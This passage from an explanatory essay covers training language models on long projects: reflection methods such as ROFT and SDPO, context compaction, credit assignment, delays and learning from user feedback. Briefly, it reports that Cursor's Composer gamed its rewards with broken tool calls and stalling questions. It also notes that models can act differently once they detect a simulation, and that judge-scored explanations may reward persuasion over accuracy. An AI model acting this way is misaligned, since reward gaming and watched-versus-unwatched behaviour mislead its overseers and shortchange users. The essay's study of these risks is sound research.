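The third row allows for the fact that some lessons repeat what the model already knows and others are wrong. If a share $o$ of the review's $b$ bits is repetition, a share $w$ of the rest is wrong, and undoing a wrong bit takes one correct bit, then

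$$u = b\,(1-o)(1-2w).$$

If 60% of the lessons are repetition and 30% of the new ones are wrong, only 16 of 100 bits are useful. If half of the new lessons are wrong, no useful bits remain. On LongRCA Bench, about seven in ten diagnoses were wrong about the step, and at that rate the reviews would do more harm than good (though some of those diagnoses missed by only a few steps). A retry can remove wrong lessons, but it doubles the length of the episode. In the table's example, a retry that removed all the mistakes would leave 28 useful bits, and training would take about a fourteenth of the tokens needed with scores alone, slightly more than it would take without the retry. Testing lessons with a retry saves tokens only if more than a third of the new ones are wrong.

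Feedback can fail to help when it repeats what a model already knows. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested SDPO with a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing code for graphics chips. The model scored 26.3% when the self-teacher saw the results of running the code and 30.4% when it didn't. Scores varied a lot between the three runs, but the version without feedback scored higher in all of them. The suggested explanation is that a model of this size already knows what it could learn from such error messages.

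The last row of the table matters most for long projects. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, models wrote answers of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens in training in 2025, and people hoped to train next on tasks of 1 million to 100 million tokens. If a project is a hundred times longer and its review still provides only 100 useful bits, the review loses its whole advantage over the score in the first row. Reviews solve the problem only if the number of useful lessons grows with the length of the project.

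### How long the training episodes have been

The main experiments on reflection and self-distillation used short episodes. Hübotter and colleagues limited SDPO's answers to 8,192 tokens and left long agent tasks to future work. Three projects trained on much longer episodes. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reflection method called ROFT. The other two, *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) and *Long-MDR* (2026), used reinforcement learning without reflections.

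| Method | Tasks | Longest episode in training |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Science questions, tool calls, contest problems | 8,192 tokens (science and tool answers averaged about 300) |
| ERL | Grid games, questions with a search tool | 8 moves or 5 turns |
| Long-MDR | Research using text and images | 128,000 tokens of context, more than 75 tool calls |
| ROFT | Repairing software | 131,072 tokens, 100 turns |
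| CompactionRL | Repairing software | Up to four contexts of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens |

The longest possible episode here is about 320,000 tokens, about a third of Ord's figure of one million. The big laboratories may train on longer episodes, but they rarely publish the lengths.

CompactionRL lets a model work beyond its context limit by having it write a summary when the context is nearly full. The model then continues with only the summary and its last two steps. It can summarize up to three times. The model is trained with reinforcement learning to do both the work and the summaries, with a reward based on the final result. On 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, training raised GLM-4.7-Flash from 50.5% to 56.0% and the larger GLM-4.5-Air from 59.8% to 66.4%, with summaries allowed both before and after training. The method is now part of the training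 of GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

So training on final results still works with episodes of this length, although a strict reading of the information argument would suggest a shorter limit. But typical episodes were probably much shorter than the maximum, since GLM-4.7-Flash wrote only about one summary per attempt in one test.

Longer episodes also create problems. In *Long-MDR*, the model initially wasted its long, resource-intensive attempts, so the researchers began with distillation and gradually increased the episode length. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on a well-chosen half of the long records produced more reliable agents than training on all of them. Training on very long records taught agents to keep working when there was nothing useful left to do.

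Self-distillation also needs changes when a task has many turns. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that showing the self-teacher a complete successful attempt can leave the student worse than before training. The self-teacher tends to copy that attempt, even where the student has already taken a different route and needs a different next step. The paper proposes condensing what happened later into a short comment on each turn instead. *HINT-SD* (2026) comments only on the turns that seem to have caused the failure. This worked better than giving feedback on every turn, but it still depends on finding the right turns.

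### Reflection on long coding tasks

ROFT comes closest to testing reflection at this scale. The model attempts a software repair, then reads a shortened record of the attempt with the test results and writes four short explanations. Each covers an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson would apply again. The model is trained only to predict the text of these explanations. Training doesn't directly reward any action or teach the model to imitate one, and the model can't see the explanations in later attempts.

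Qwen3.5-4B solved 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 48.0% after GRPO and 49.2% after ROFT. The gap is only six problems out of 500, but a 9-billion-parameter model also did better with ROFT (58.8% against 55.8%). On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO reached 25.3%, while the paper gives 26.8% for ROFT in its summary and 29.0% in its results. More impressively, ROFT reached 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 1.3 hours, while GRPO needed 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%.

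Light and colleagues also looked at which steps training made more likely. After ROFT, 32% of the steps that GPT-6 Astra had labelled correct had become more likely, compared with 21% of those it had labelled incorrect. After GRPO, the shares were almost equal, at 44% and 45%. The explanations therefore seem to have helped with credit assignment, although nobody checked the labels independently.

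ERL, which gained 81 points on Sokoban, gained only 1.4 on SWE-bench Verified in the same study. Light and colleagues used their own adaptation of ERL, which may not have been the best version, but the result fits the suspicion that Sokoban's fixed hidden rules suited ERL unusually well.

There are also signs that ROFT wouldn't learn more from longer projects. The model saw at most 24,000 characters of each record, or roughly 6,000 tokens, with the middle cut from longer ones. Each explanation was a short paragraph, however long the attempt was. ROFT's training scores levelled off after about 20 updates, and Light and colleagues suspect that the explanations had become repetitive.

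They also trained the model on single problems that it had failed 64 times in a row. After 40 updates, it solved one of them 1.75% of the time and another 3.29%. This is weak evidence that the model learned from failures alone, because with a pass rate of 1.75% from the start, it would have failed all 64 attempts about a third of the time.

### Delay, cost and luck

A better review doesn't make a project's result arrive sooner. If the shop's new accounting system has to run for a month before anyone knows whether it works, a model that waits for each result before starting the next project gets twelve rounds of learning a year. A company could run 10,000 projects at the same time, but none of them could benefit from the others' lessons.

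The model may also have changed a great deal by the time the result arrives. Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor, who lead the London reinforcement-learning company General Reasoning, explain in *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026) that training usually continues while attempts are still running, so a finished attempt may come from an older version of the model. In their experience, a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. ROFT updated its model about every seven minutes. At that pace, a month-long attempt would lag by about 6,000 updates unless training stopped to wait for it.

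Each episode also costs money. Light and colleagues put the price of their 40-update GRPO run at $500, or about four cents for each of its 11,576 attempts. But a small model made those attempts on isolated copies of software projects. A month of real work would also take up the time of the accountant and the shop's staff, and a failed migration could cost the shop much more than the computing.

Luck limits how much anyone can learn from a result. In General Reasoning's KellyBench, agents develop forecasting models and bet on a season of Premier League football, starting with £100,000. All the leading models tested lost money on average. But one season is weak evidence of a bettor's skill. Suppose an agent places 300 equal bets a season at even odds and wins 51% of them in the long run. It would still lose money in about one season out of three, and it would take around 33 seasons for its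 expected profit to be two standard deviations above zero. A review that compares all 300 forecasts with the results uses much more of the evidence than the final balance does, but those results still depend partly on chance.

Repeating a task is the usual way to average out luck, but this also gets harder as projects get longer. *Interconnects* notes that reinforcement learning relies on many tries at each of many similar problems, often in parallel, and that the hardest problems allow less of this. The shop will move its records only once. If the migration fails, a second attempt won't be a repeat of the same task, because the first will have changed the database and made the accountant more cautious.

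### Signals before the end

One partial answer is not to wait for the final result. A critic, the kind of second model that GRPO dropped, estimates at each point how well a project will turn out. If $V(x_t)$ is its estimate at step $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward received there, the model can learn from

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the agent finds that January's total doesn't match the receipts, and the critic's estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.4. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward yet, $\delta_t$ is −0.3, and training can use it weeks before the project ends.

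However, the critic's estimates usually come from the results of earlier projects. If none of those projects included a time-zone mistake, its estimate may stay at 0.7 until the final check. Taylor and Taylor recommend critics for long tasks but warn that errors in the estimates carry over into the model's training.

CompactionRL also uses a critic. Each summary splits an episode into separately trained segments, and putting the final score at the end of every segment makes early steps look closer to the result than they were. Li and colleagues correct for this by giving a segment less credit the more trained tokens come after it. *RECAP* (2026) also adds a direct signal for the quality of each summary, because so many later actions affect the final result. But *QwenGyre* (2026), a system for training on very long episodes, gives every piece of an episode the same advantage. *The Horizon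 Gap* (2026), a survey, calls credit assignment the central technical problem of training for long tasks. It cites work in which smaller models benefited from rewards for each stage and larger ones learned faster with simpler rewards, so no single design is likely to suit every model.

(Long projects may also need less training on complete episodes than this suggests. *Interconnects* interprets OpenAI's description of its Deep Research agent to mean that training improved the individual steps, and that prompting and longer running times then combined them into long pieces of work.)

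### Replays and pooled experience

A simulation can shorten the wait. KellyBench replays a football season from historical data, so an agent doesn't need a year to learn how its bets turned out. The shop could copy its database and let agents practise the migration on the copy.

But a simulation leaves things out. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer, says the hardest part to simulate is the user, who oversees the agent and gives it directions. Models can also sometimes detect that they are in a simulation, and Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that they then behave differently than they do with real users.

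Many copies of a model could also work on different projects and pool what they learn. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress*, describes Millidge's suggestion that agents could do jobs, then distill their lessons back into a central model. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand would learn less.

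When projects are pooled, new lessons can become scarce quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 lessons to learn in a line of work, and each project has a 1% chance of revealing any given one. The first 100 projects would reveal about 634 different lessons, and the next 100 would add only about 232. In reality, some lessons are common and others very rare, so the common ones would run out even sooner, while the rare ones might take thousands of projects to appear. Pooling would still help a company with ten shops a lot, because few lessons would have come up twice.

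### Learning from products in use

Companies that already have many users can train on their behavior. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how Cursor trained Tab, its code-completion model, on whether users accepted or rejected suggestions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. If each request provided one bit, the million bits in the cost model would arrive in under four minutes.

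Cursor later did something similar with Composer. It converts users' reactions into rewards and can produce a new version of the model every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results, Composer's edits stayed in place 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These improvements are small, but they came from real work rather than simulated users.

According to the same summary, Composer learned to exploit the rewards. It sometimes made broken tool calls to avoid a negative reward, or asked unnecessary questions to put off an edit.

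These signals are plentiful because they come soon after each action. They measure whether a user liked an edit, but an edit the user keeps today may still cause a failure three months later. The summary lists longer agent tasks among Cursor's plans. For now, this is good evidence that a company can learn cheaply from millions of short interactions, but little evidence about learning from a project's eventual outcome.

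### When nobody can check the result

Some long projects never reliably show whether a decision was good. If a company follows an agent's advice to open a second shop and the shop does badly, nobody can know how the company would have done without the second shop. The lesson then depends on an opinion from the model, a person or another model acting as judge.

Training on opinions can work well for some purposes. Taylor and Taylor recall that people preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained partly on people's ratings, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But people could read those answers in a few minutes, and an explanation of why a year-long strategy failed is much harder to judge. If training rewards explanations that a judge finds convincing, the model can earn more reward by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

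ROFT avoids that incentive because no judge scores its explanations. The model also reached the same 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified when Light and colleagues removed the final test results from what it read. They suggest that the record already contained enough evidence, including the output of tests that the agent had run itself. Test results still influenced the training, because the researchers had chosen problems that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn without reading the final results when it works on software it can test, but it doesn't show that the same is true of advice that nobody can test.

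ROFT doesn't check whether its explanations are true. In another experiment, Light and colleagues asked the model to explain how it could have solved each successful task more directly. Its later attempts used about 12% fewer tokens, although the training didn't penalise length. If explanations can change behaviour this easily, false explanations probably can too.

A search found no experiment that rewarded explanations for convincing a judge and then measured how well the model did on later long projects. Researchers could run one on projects whose results they can check but keep hidden during training. One copy of a model would learn from the explanations a judge liked best, and another from those that led to a successful retry. Both would then work on new projects.
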